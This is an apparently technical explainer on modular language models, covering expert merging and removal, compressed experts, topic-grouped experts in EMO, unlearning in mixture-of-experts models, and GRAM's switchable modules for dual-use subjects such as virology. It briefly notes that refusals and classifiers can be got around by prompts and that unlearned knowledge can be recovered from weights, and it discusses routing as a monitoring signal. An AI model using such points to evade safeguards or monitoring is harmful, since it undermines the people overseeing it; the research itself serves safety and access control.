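BAR lacks the exact removal that FlexOlmo offers with an untuned router. This is an inference from BAR's design, since Morrison and colleagues don't test removal.

Take one attention weight that starts at 1.00. Reinforcement learning moves it to 1.40 in the mathematics run and 0.80 in the code run, and the tool-use and safety runs leave it alone. The merged model gets the average, 1.05. If the developer later deletes the code expert, the weight stays at 1.05, whereas a model that had never included code would have (1.40 + 1.00 + 1.00)/3, or 1.13. In general, if training expert i changes a shared weight by δᵢ, and there are k new experts, the merged weight is

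w = w₀ + (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₖ)/k,

and deleting expert i leaves δᵢ/k in place. Documents used only in mid-training leave a trace too. The shared parameters are frozen at that stage, but those documents shape the expert, and the expert then affects every later update to the shared parameters.

A developer who has kept each run's version of the shared parameters can avoid this by averaging them again without the code run and retraining the router without the code examples. This gives the same model BAR would have produced without the code data, since the other runs did not use it. It takes little computation, but someone who has only the merged model can't do it.

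Any influence that remains in the averaged weights may be faint. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) trained six small models to judge film reviews, each with a different artificial shortcut, such as a special token that gave away the answer. Averaging the models' weights almost eliminated the shortcuts but preserved the ability to judge reviews. By analogy, material in only one expert's data may fade, while material in several experts' data is more likely to survive. This is not evidence of exact removal, because a shortcut that no longer affects a model's answers may still leave a trace in its weights.

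Another design keeps removal exact by leaving the shared weights unchanged. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) start with experts already trained by reinforcement learning. They collect each expert's correct answers and use them to train a soft prompt, a list of 256 vectors placed before the user's question, that makes the original frozen model answer like the expert. To combine experts, they place the prompts one after another. With prompts for instructions, science, code and mathematics, the average score of a model with four billion weights rose from 50.4 to 67.8, matching the score of a single model that learned from all four experts together.

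Dropping a prompt removes everything it contributed, but the prompts interact. Without the mathematics prompt, the science score fell by 6.5 points and the code score rose by 1.9. Zhang and colleagues tested combinations on only one model. Each prompt also takes up 256 positions in the model's input and still needs a fully trained expert to imitate.

A soft prompt can be separated from the model, but reading it doesn't show what it does. In most of the models that Zhang and colleagues examined, the prompt's vectors moved far from the words they started from, yet most were still closest to their starting word. The researchers had to compare the model's predictions with and without one mathematics prompt to find that it mainly made the model check intermediate results. The prompt closed 87% of the gap between the original model's predictions and the expert's, while written instructions telling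 the model to check its work closed at most 2%.

### FlexMoRE: experts of different sizes

BAR's experts are full-size, like FlexOlmo's, and each adds 4.3 billion weights. Experts this large were a problem for Danish Foundation Models, a project that aims to let hospitals, universities and small companies download only the experts they need and run them on their own machines. Ai2 reports that researchers on the project independently built *FlexMoRE* to reduce FlexOlmo's memory requirements.

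They did not train new experts. They took six of FlexOlmo's and subtracted the public expert's weights from each, leaving a table of changes for every weight matrix. They then approximated each table with one of lower rank. A rank-1 table works like a multiplication table, in which each entry is a number for its row times a number for its column. A table of rank r is the sum of r such tables. If W₀ is a public matrix and Wᵢ the expert's version, the compressed expert uses

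W₀ + BA ≈ Wᵢ,

where B has r columns and A has r rows. For a matrix of 4,096 by 11,008, the full table of changes has 45 million entries, while rank 16 needs only 16 × (4,096 + 11,008), or about 242,000. Above a rank of roughly 3,000, the compressed version takes more space than the original.

The researchers tried a range of ranks and chose the best for each expert on nine multiple-choice tests:

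| Expert | Chosen rank | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| News | 1 | 1.5 million |
| Academic papers | 8 | 12 million |
| Code | 64 | 93 million |
| Creative writing | 128 | 186 million |
| Reddit | 128 | 186 million |
| Mathematics | 2,048 | 2.97 billion |

With these experts and the public one, the model has 10.75 billion weights, less than a third of the full-size version's 33.27 billion. With four experts active, it averaged 47.18 on six groups of tests, compared with 45.46 for the full-size version. The mathematics expert accounts for 86% of the weights added to the public model, and it was the only one of the six experts that did worse when compressed. Deletion should be as exact as in FlexOlmo, because each compressed expert depends only on the public weights and its owner's expert.

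*FlexMoRE* concludes that reasoning needs higher ranks than knowledge does. The typical expert did best at a rank of about 4 on the MMLU exam questions, and at a rank between 2,048 and 4,096 on the BBH reasoning tasks. But these tests are a poor measure of what most of the experts learned, because none of them involves writing news, poetry or code. The creative-writing expert got its best MMLU score at rank 4, though its data is unlikely to have taught it much law or chemistry. A simpler explanation is that a low rank keeps the expert close to the public model, which could already answer the questions. The tests also don't show whether an expert reduced from 4.3 billion weights to 1.5 million can still write news, which a newspaper would want to know.

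The finding about reasoning may also depend on how the researchers made the experts smaller. Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train experts that were low-rank from the start, including one for mathematics, and these scored within 1.4 points of full-size experts on every test. *FlexMoRE* allows training low-rank experts directly but tests only compressed ones, so its mathematics expert might need fewer than three billion weights if trained directly at a low rank.

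## EMO: expert groups that form without labels

The experts in FlexOlmo and BAR have known contents because someone chose the data for each one. Ordinary MoE models also have experts, often 128 in each layer. If some of these specialized in medicine and others in law, a hospital could load only the medical experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, tested this idea on an ordinary MoE that they had trained themselves. Keeping only the quarter of the experts that the model used most on a subject lowered its scores on exam questions in that subject by about 10 points. They also trained a second model, EMO, whose experts form groups by topic although nobody labels the training data. Keeping only a quarter of EMO's experts lowered its scores by about one point.

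### What ordinary experts respond to

To see how the ordinary model divided work among its experts, the researchers recorded the router's probabilities for the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents, then grouped the tokens into 32 clusters with similar routing. The clusters were mostly grammatical, such as prepositions, proper names, definite articles and forms of "to be". Ai2's announcement of the model, *EMO* (2026), gives the example of a health article whose largest cluster was "Possessives & Definite Articles". The model routed much of the article like any other text that contains "the" or "your". Because text on any subject contains such words, it uses most of the experts.

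A router has little to work with, since it only multiplies a token's vector by a matrix. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out that tokens with similar vectors must therefore get similar scores:

‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖,

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of two tokens, P is the router's matrix, and ‖P‖ is the most by which P can stretch a vector. They prove a tighter version and find the expected pattern in five models. On this account, specialization comes from how the rest of the model arranges its vectors. Explaining why an expert runs is then at least as hard as explaining that arrangement, which nobody can yet do in general.

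They also compared the experts that three MoE models used when processing 60 reasoning models' written solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems. Solutions to the same problem by two reasoning models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same as solutions to different problems by one reasoning model. Routing therefore depended about as much on which model wrote the solution as on the mathematics in it.

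Routing shows which experts run, but a model may not need all of them. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested this by switching off experts in Command A+, a model with 218 billion weights. Before the test, they fixed a group of 16 of the 128 experts for each of six areas: Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning. A group counted as a module if switching it off hurt its own area more than switching off 16 random experts did, and hurt every other area at most a third as much.

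Only the Arabic group passed under the stricter statistical rule. Switching off that group raised perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49, while the largest effect on another language was well within the limit. Under a looser rule, Spanish and mathematics also passed, though Spanish did so by only 0.002, and code failed by 0.009. The result for mathematics also depended on the measure. Its experts looked separate when the researchers measured the probability the model gave to correct solutions, but when the model had to solve problems itself, switching them off also hurt general reasoning. Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic stands apart because of its script and vocabulary, while mathematics and code share machinery with other kinds of reasoning.

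### Narrow roles and scattered topics

Other researchers, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), found experts that a person can describe. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, they collected the texts on which an expert changed the model's internal vectors most, and had a language model describe the expert's role in one sentence. They tested the description by having a language model use it to pick out other texts on which the expert was active. Most descriptions scored above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The roles were narrow, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, or completing rules from role-playing games.

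Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, reached a similar conclusion with sparse autoencoders, which they used to split the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B into about a million features each. Because an MoE layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, they could divide the activity of each feature exactly among the experts:

f = Σ gⱼ (w · uⱼ) + b.

Here gⱼ is the router's weight for expert j, uⱼ is that expert's output, and w and b are the autoencoder's values for the feature. In layer 30, the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied 51% of its activity on average, although the largest router weight averaged only 23%. The researchers found one expert for Java and another for web pages, and separate experts for geometry and for arithmetic and polynomials.

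Experts look less neatly divided by subject in *RouterInterp*, by Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026). For each expert, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and assigned each feature to one of about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had a single subject, all 20 would be in one group. In gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, each expert's features fell into about 11 groups on average, compared with about 17 if features were assigned at random. Lasy and colleagues argue that unrelated subjects can share an expert with little interference because they rarely appear together.

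These results are easier to reconcile at the level of neurons, the individual units inside an expert. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined six models and selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to each kind of text, such as medicine or code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. The neurons for one kind of text were spread over experts that also served other kinds. So ordinary models do organize their work by topic, but the boundaries between topics don't match those between experts.

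The choice of model also matters. Herbst and colleagues got their highest scores on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Zhuo and colleagues also studied. Salomone and colleagues found separate groups of language and task experts in the same model. Herbst and colleagues attribute their scores to its sparse routing, which runs eight of 128 experts for each token. But Command A+ has the same ratio, apart from one expert that always runs, and its groups mostly failed the test. Another possible reason is how Qwen3's developers balanced work among experts, which also mattered for EMO.

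Even an expert with a clear role may not be a usable module. A medical question requires grammar, general knowledge and perhaps arithmetic, and if each of these depends on different experts, a hospital has to load them all. Xiros, Damianos and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magnitude*, describe their redesigned router as modular because its experts follow linguistic structure more closely. The redesign improved the scores of their small models, but experts organized by grammar are of little use to someone who wants to load only the experts for one subject.

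### Unlearning that only redirects

Unlearning adjusts whichever weights most easily make the unwanted text less likely, and in an MoE these may be the router's. *SEUF* (2024) reported that, as unlearning proceeds, the router increasingly sends text on the unwanted subject to experts that did not hold the knowledge. The model stops producing the material, but the experts that hold it can remain largely intact. Unlearning also changes the experts that now receive this text, which makes the model worse at other tasks.

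In *GRIP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that someone with access to the weights could still recover some of the knowledge. When they limited how far unlearning could change the router, it had to change the experts instead, and much less knowledge was recoverable. For a data owner, this means that rerouting suppresses knowledge without removing it. A model's failure to give information about a subject is even weaker evidence of removal in an MoE than in a model without a router.

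### One pool of experts for each document

EMO restricts the router's choices during training. Wang, Bhagia and Min observe that the tokens in a document are usually about the same subject, so document boundaries can replace labels.

For each document, EMO averages the router's probabilities over all the tokens and keeps the d experts with the highest averages. These experts are the document's pool:

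pool = the d experts with the highest values of (1/T) Σ pₜ,

where T is the number of tokens and pₜ holds the router's probabilities for token t. The router then sets the probability of every other expert to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and picks each token's k experts from the pool.

This example uses a layer with four experts, a pool of two, and one active expert per token. The document has three tokens, "The patient recovered", and the probabilities are invented.

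| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Ordinary choice | EMO's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.55 | Expert 4 | Expert 2 |
| patient | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Expert 1 | Expert 1 |
| recovered | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Expert 2 | Expert 2 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | | |

Experts 1 and 2 have the highest averages and form the pool. An ordinary router would send "The" to expert 4, which handles articles in this example. EMO excludes expert 4 and rescales the probabilities for experts 1 and 2 to 0.15/0.35 = 0.43 and 0.20/0.35 = 0.57, so "The" goes to expert 2. In a document about football, the pool might be experts 3 and 4, and "The" would go to one of them. Each group must therefore learn enough grammar for its own subjects, with help from a shared expert that runs on every token.

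### Balancing the work across documents

Left alone, a router tends to send almost everything to a few experts, and the others learn little. Developers therefore add a load-balancing penalty to the loss:

L = n Σ fᵢPᵢ,

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. Many training programs compute this penalty separately on each processor, which may hold only a few documents at a time.

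This conflicts with EMO's pools. Suppose a processor holds one document, whose tokens and probability are split equally between experts 1 and 2. The penalty is 4 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2. Using all four experts equally would lower it to 1, so the penalty pushes tokens toward experts 3 and 4, which the document's pool excludes. Now suppose the calculation also covers a second document, whose tokens and probability are split equally between experts 3 and 4. Every fᵢ and Pᵢ is then 0.25 and the penalty is 1, so both documents can stay within their pools.

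Wang, Bhagia and Min therefore combined the token counts from all processors before computing the penalty. Without this step, training was unstable. They took the method from Qwen3, and it may help explain why researchers find clearer specialization in that model. Lasy and colleagues argue that balancing over small batches scatters a subject across experts, because tokens from a few documents on a few subjects must then be spread over all the experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove, in a simplified model, that balancing trains the router to ignore whatever the tokens in a batch have in common, which in a small batch could include their subject. But balancing over more tokens does not produce usable groups by itself. The ordinary model in the EMO comparison appears to have done this too, and it still needed most of its experts.

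### Why the pool size varies

In early versions of EMO, every document had a pool of 32 experts. The resulting model worked better with 32 experts than with any other number, including all of them. The researchers then drew the pool size, d, at random for each document, from eight to all 127 experts available to the router. The table gives accuracy on the MMLU exam questions for models trained on 130 billion tokens.

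| Pool size in training | 8 experts kept | 16 kept | 32 kept | 64 kept | All 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 | 29.6 | 34.4 | 36.6 | 35.6 | 33.6 |
| Random | 33.7 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 37.7 | 38.1 |

Random sizes helped at every point, even at 32.

### How much a subset can do

The final model has 14 billion weights and uses one billion of them for each token. Each layer has 128 experts, including the shared one, and eight run at a time. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained it on one trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more in a final stage. They also trained an ordinary MoE with the same architecture on the same data. They say EMO matches the ordinary model when all the experts are available, but it scores slightly lower on four of the five sets of tests.

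| Test | Ordinary MoE | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 13.9 | 12.0 |

The average difference is one point. The same four scores were also lower in the shorter runs of 130 billion tokens, so the pools probably lower scores slightly.

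The researchers chose a subset of experts for each subject by running sample questions through the model, averaging the router's probabilities, and keeping the experts with the highest averages in each layer. A single sample question was enough if it came with a few worked examples. With 25% of the experts, EMO lost about one point on average, while the ordinary model lost about 10. With 12.5%, EMO lost about three points and the ordinary model about 15. According to Ai2, the ordinary model's smallest subsets often scored about the same as random guessing or worse.

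They also tried adding pools late, by training an ordinary model for one trillion tokens and using pools only in the final 50 billion. On MMLU, this recovered part of the benefit:

| Experts kept | EMO | Pools only in the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

A developer with a finished MoE might therefore be able to make it more modular without starting again, though less so than EMO.

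EMO scored 12.2 on GSM8K with 16 experts and 12.0 with all 128. This is less impressive than it looks, because the full model solves only about one problem in eight, so its score had little room to fall. The written answers are more revealing. On a problem about how much longer Harry slept than James, the ordinary model with eight experts repeated "2005" over and over, while EMO with eight experts worked through the steps and got the right answer. On another problem, about the yearly cost of car washes, EMO with eight experts wrote sensible sentences but gave the cost for one month.

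The averages for MMLU and MMLU-Pro leave out the category "other", which collects miscellaneous subjects. In that category, subsets of EMO did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch, but on the remaining subjects they matched or beat such models. Wang, Bhagia and Min consider this natural for a modular model, and one would expect it if each group of experts covers a limited range of topics. A company whose users ask about all kinds of subjects would therefore gain little from loading a subset.

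### What the groups have in common

The researchers repeated their clustering study on EMO. This time the clusters corresponded to subjects such as health, news reporting, US politics, and reviews of films and books. Most tokens from a document fell into the same cluster, and in the health article almost every token went to the health cluster. The first tokens of documents formed a separate cluster, since the model had no context yet. By the second token, the routing had usually settled into a pattern that often lasted for the rest of the document.

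The training rule encourages tokens from one document to end up together, so it is more interesting that different health articles share a cluster, although nothing in the training data marked them as related. A language model wrote the cluster names, so they are only summaries, but a second study used categories that people had defined. It compared average expert use across 24 subject areas in 20 million web documents. On a scale where 1 means identical use, most pairs of areas scored above 0.6 in the ordinary model. Scores in EMO were generally below 0.4, and expert use was more similar for related subjects than for unrelated ones. The differences were clearest in the later layers, while early layers showed little division by subject in either model.

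### Retraining a group and putting it back

If a group of experts covers one subject, a developer might improve that group separately and return it to the model, much as BAR's developers replaced their code expert. In a first attempt, Wang, Bhagia and Min extracted 32 experts, trained them further as a small model, and put them back in place of the originals. The full model improved but did not do as well as the small model on its own, possibly because the small model's router could choose only among the retrained experts, while the full model's router could also choose others.

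EMO's developers give no figures for this test and do not say whether performance on other subjects fell. It could have, because EMO's groups can overlap. If an expert helps with both health and biology, retraining the health group changes that expert for both. BAR's developers, by contrast, checked every category after replacing an expert.

### Expert use as a monitoring signal

EMO's routing roughly indicates what subject the model is treating a text as. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest using this to monitor the model. For example, an answer to a mathematics question might need a closer look if the model relied heavily on experts associated with creative writing or low-quality web pages. They list this as a future direction and have not tested it. A test would need to measure how often such mismatches occur in good answers, as when a mathematics problem is told as a story, and how often they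 occur in bad ones. A false statement about medicine might well use the same experts as a true one.

A monitor would also have to track expert use throughout the answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that the later layers of gpt-oss-20b used the same experts to read an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. Expert use diverged only as the model wrote its answer to the question. In another model, they found that similar routing on two prompts did not predict similar routing in the answers. Both models were ordinary MoEs, and nobody has repeated the tests on EMO.

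The group names describe when experts run, but not what they compute. The subset tests show that the chosen experts are enough for a subject, but the experts left out may also contain a good deal of knowledge about it. This affects the researchers' further proposal to switch off groups associated with gambling or adult content in products for children, or to restrict access to biomedical knowledge. To support it, someone would have to remove a group and check that the model loses that subject and little else, as Salomone and colleagues did with Command A+. GRAM's developers isolate risky topics on purpose instead of relying on groups that happen to form.

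EMO gives the owner of a particular source even less control. A group for film and book reviews contains what the model learned from thousands of publications, and readers can't tell from its name which of them influenced an answer. What the model learns from a source is also not confined to one group. Pool sizes were evenly distributed from eight to 127 experts, so the average pool had about 67, and roughly four in five documents had a pool of more than 32. Every document also helped to train the attention layers and the shared expert. Deleting the fiction experts would damage the model's ability to write fiction and still leave traces of any one novel in the remaining weights.

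## GRAM: switching capabilities on and off

EMO's expert groups form on their own, so a developer has to find out afterwards which experts cover a subject. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) instead decide before training which weights will hold each subject. They want a company to be able to offer the same model with advanced virology knowledge to a vetted biosecurity laboratory and without it to everyone else. They developed their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), at AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, which makes Claude.

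Virology is a dual-use subject, because the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make weapons. AI companies currently train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers that block them, and limit some models to approved customers. Refusals and classifiers leave the knowledge in the weights, and people can find prompts that get around them. Limiting access to a whole model leaves customers who aren't approved for virology with a weaker model for every other subject too. With data filtering, a company could train one model on everything and another on everything except virology, but covering every combination of four sensitive subjects would take 16 training runs.

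### Deciding which weights a text may change

The idea behind GRAM comes from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. Ordinary training lets every text change every weight. Gradient routing lets the developer choose, for each text or even each token, which weights may change. The model makes its prediction in the usual way. But when the training program works backward through the network to compute the gradient, it multiplies the signal at chosen points by a mask, usually 1 to let it through or 0 to block it. For a layer with output a and mask m, the code replaces the output with

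m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The two terms always add up to a, so the mask affects what the model learns from the text but not what it predicts.

Suppose a model predicts c + v, where c is a general weight, v is reserved for virology, and both start at zero. The correct answer for a virology text is 10. Ordinary training raises both weights equally until each reaches 5, so deleting v still leaves a prediction of 5. If a mask blocks the gradient to c, v rises to 10, and deleting it returns the prediction to zero.

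Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. They wanted to remove what it learned from stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, about a fifth of the total. They added neurons to some layers, steered the learning from chosen tokens in those stories into the new neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. A short round of fine-tuning on other stories then repaired some of the damage. When every forest story had a label, filtering those stories out of the training data gave the removal hardest to reverse. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did. However, the more text they routed, the worse the model performed on the other stories.

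The damage was also plain in a larger model with 700 million weights. The researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss more on general web text (by 1.94) than on biology texts (by 1.69). The intended difference appeared only after fine-tuning on general text and a little retraining on biology, which left the loss 0.03 above its original level on general text and 0.18 above it on biology.

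That last figure was almost the same, 0.17, when Cloud and colleagues left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the method had removed more than the words they chose. Similarly, when they routed only the token "California" to one position in another model's internal vectors, that position also came to represent Oregon, Sacramento and other related names.

They call this effect absorption. In the example with c and v, suppose labeled texts have already raised v to 8, and the program then trains on an unlabeled virology text without masking anything. The prediction falls short by 2, so with a step size of 0.1 the general weight c rises by 0.2. A developer who relies on filtering would train on the same text without v, so the prediction would fall short by 10 and c would rise by 1. Once v predicts most of the text correctly, c has little left to learn.

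### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues improved the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025). They point out that a mask on a layer's output also distorts the gradients of the layers before it and still lets unwanted text change some of the weights it should protect. Their version, selective gradient masking, computes every gradient normally and then zeroes the gradients of the weights that must not change. To hold biology knowledge, they reserved 64 of each block's 4,096 neurons and one of its 32 attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer.

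| Training text | Biology weights during prediction | Do the biology weights change? | Do the other weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | On | Yes | No |
| No label | On | Yes | Yes |
| Labeled as general | Off | No | Yes |

During training, GRAM switches off the biology weights on text labeled as general, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabeled text can update all the weights, and absorption should then concentrate most of what the model learns about biology in the biology weights.

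Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, using Wikipedia's own classifier to find the biology articles. They compared it with models trained on filtered data. One filter removed only biology, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. Higher figures are better for biology, and lower figures are better for other subjects.

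| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Filtering biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filtering biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The filtered models did better than the ordinary model on other subjects because the computation saved by filtering went to training them on more text about those subjects. Filtering the related subjects as well greatly reduced knowledge of medicine and chemistry and removed hardly any more knowledge of biology. Masking removed the most biology knowledge, but simple filtering came close and had much smaller side effects. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that filtering might be practical in a case like this.

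The researchers expect masking to matter more when labels are poor, and tested this with stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they removed the Spanish weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is equivalent to only about 0.7% of the unlabeled Spanish leaking into the remaining weights. Larger models leaked less, though the largest had only 64 million weights.

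Strict masking has a drawback for the biosecurity laboratory, which wants a model that knows biology well. Only the few reserved weights could learn from the biology articles, so before deletion the Wikipedia model was weak enough at biology that an ordinary model could match it with 85% less computation. When the researchers reserved more neurons and let biology text change some of the shared weights too, that figure fell to 30%. After deletion it was 88%, so the removal was somewhat weaker than with strict masking.

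### A batch of virology and a batch of general text

GRAM makes this compromise adjustable. In each block, it places a small feed-forward network for each sensitive subject beside the ordinary one, which Roland and colleagues call the core. In their model with 800 million weights, the core has 6,400 neurons per block and each module adds 640. The outputs add up to

y = C(x) + Σ mᵢEᵢ(x),

where C is the core, Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. There is no router. During training, the label on the text determines which modules run, and afterwards whoever operates the model decides.

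When a batch consists of virology papers, the core and the virology module both run in each block, while the modules for other subjects stay off. The program compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens and computes the gradient. It always updates the virology module. It also has a 50% chance of updating the shared parameters, which include the core, the attention layers and the embeddings; otherwise they stay frozen.

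The program usually runs a batch of general web text through the shared parameters alone. One time in five, it also switches on a randomly chosen module and updates both the module and the shared parameters. The shared parameters therefore learn to work with or without a module.

| Batch | What runs | What always changes | What sometimes changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | Shared parameters and virology module | Virology module | Shared parameters, half the time |
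| General | Shared parameters, with a random module one time in five | Shared parameters | The random module, when it runs |

Deleting the virology module therefore isn't the same as never having trained on virology. Virology text changes the shared parameters directly in half of its batches. It also affects them indirectly, because they sometimes learn from general text while the virology module is running. If both probabilities were zero, the shared parameters would never depend on virology and removal would be exact, as in FlexOlmo with an untuned router. GRAM gives up exact removal for a better model, so the effect of deleting a module has to be tested.

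### The compute ratio

Removing a subject raises the model's loss on it, but a rise of 0.2 can mean a little or a lot, because loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later. Roland and colleagues therefore convert losses into training time. They train an ordinary model on all the data, record how its loss on each subject falls, and fit a smooth curve to the results. For any other model, they then calculate

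compute ratio = steps the ordinary model needed to reach that loss / steps in its whole training.

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology is 4.19 after 6,000 steps and 3.98 at the end. A model with a loss of 4.19 has a compute ratio of 0.6, and a model with a loss below 3.98 has a ratio above 1.

Much of a virology paper is ordinary English, which a model can learn to predict without training on any virology. A ratio of 0.6 therefore does not mean that the model has kept 60% of its virology capability.

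### Children's stories

The first experiment used two million computer-written children's stories, each labeled with one of 48 topics. Roland and colleagues took the first four topics alphabetically, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline, and gave each its own module in a model with 26 million weights. The other 44 topics served as general text. For comparison, they trained five models on filtered data. Four of these models each saw one of the chosen topics, and the fifth saw none of them.

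They also tested two alternatives that do not require a full training run for every version. In the first, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the developer trains a base model on general text only, freezes it, and trains a small adapter for each subject, in the same low-rank form as *FlexMoRE*'s experts. The second, MaxEnt, is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens when it reads unwanted text.

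The last column of the table gives the ratio on removed topics after someone has fine-tuned the model on a small sample of them.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

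GRAM nearly matches filtering in every column. The filtered models score 0.78 on topics they never saw, so 0.77 is about as low as a successful removal should go. LoRA's lower scores on removed topics partly reflect a base model that is worse at stories in general. With MaxEnt, fine-tuning brought back almost everything, which suggests the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

In one test, the researchers gave the models the opening of a story in which a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. With the alien module on, GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, Samuel saw tiny robots working in the fields. A filtered model, trained without any alien stories, also put a robot in the story.

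The stories also show what the shared parameters gain from the sensitive text. The ratio was 0.88 on topics kept and 0.69 on topics removed when text on the chosen topics never changed the shared parameters directly, and 1.04 and 0.89 when it always did. A developer has to choose a setting between these two extremes, and for the stories Roland and colleagues let the shared parameters change in 30% of the batches.

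### Four dual-use domains

The second experiment used real text. The general data was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and scientific papers. The four sensitive domains had about 40 million tokens each, or 0.25% of the total. They were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The general data included ordinary scientific papers in the same format as the sensitive ones, so that the results would measure more than whether a model had learned that format.

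With 800 million weights, GRAM and LoRA performed about as well as the filtered models. They stayed close to the ordinary model on general text and the domains they kept, and lost about as much as the filtered models on the domains they removed. Fine-tuning recovered the removed domains no more easily than in the filtered models, but it reversed most of MaxEnt's unlearning. Filtering needed five full training runs to produce its five versions, whereas GRAM and LoRA used the computation of one.

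GRAM did slightly better than filtering on the domains it kept, but this is weak evidence of an advantage. In most GRAM runs, the training program diluted the modules' updates by mixing in gradients from general text, and the researchers compensated by sampling the sensitive data three or four times as often.

LoRA offers a stronger guarantee of removal than GRAM. Its base model never trains on the sensitive text, so deleting an adapter restores a model that never depended on that text, provided the text was labelled correctly. Roland and colleagues expect low-rank adapters to struggle when a domain has much more data, because a small adapter has limited capacity. In their tests, they also trained low-rank adapters with GRAM's procedure and small feed-forward networks with LoRA's, and the results depended mainly on the training procedure rather than the shape of the module.

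A GRAM module is more inspectable than a group of EMO's experts because it has a stated role that the researchers tested. As they raised the module's output from zero to full strength, performance on its domain rose to about the ordinary model's level, while performance on general text stayed the same. In a few example sentences, deleting a module mainly affected specialist terms such as "fission". But each module contains 49 million weights with no stated meaning. A reader can't tell which of them help with vaccines and which with weapons, so the laboratory has to switch both capabilities on or off together.

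### From 50 million to five billion weights

In the third experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, the largest with five billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They compared versions that kept virology and removed the other three domains. At every size, GRAM and LoRA gave results close to those of filtering. The compute ratio on removed domains fell as the models grew, so larger models were further behind an ordinary model of the same size there.

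In their summary of the work, Roland and colleagues state that larger models are still better at the removed domains in absolute terms. Suppose a small ordinary model has a loss of 3.5 on nuclear physics and the version without the module has 3.7, while a large ordinary model has 2.6 and its version without the module has 3.0. The gap is twice as big for the large model, but its version without the module still predicts nuclear physics better than the small ordinary model does. For someone worried about misuse, absolute performance matters more than the gap.

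The results for later fine-tuning also look better at larger sizes partly because the researchers used the same amount of fine-tuning text for every model, so it was a smaller share of what a larger model had read. They expect someone with much more text to recover part of a removed domain, even from a filtered model. The results for the two largest sizes come from a single run each. At five billion weights, GRAM's score on virology was higher than intended because the researchers had fixed the fault that diluted the modules' updates but were still using the sensitive data more often.

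### Combining modules and missing labels

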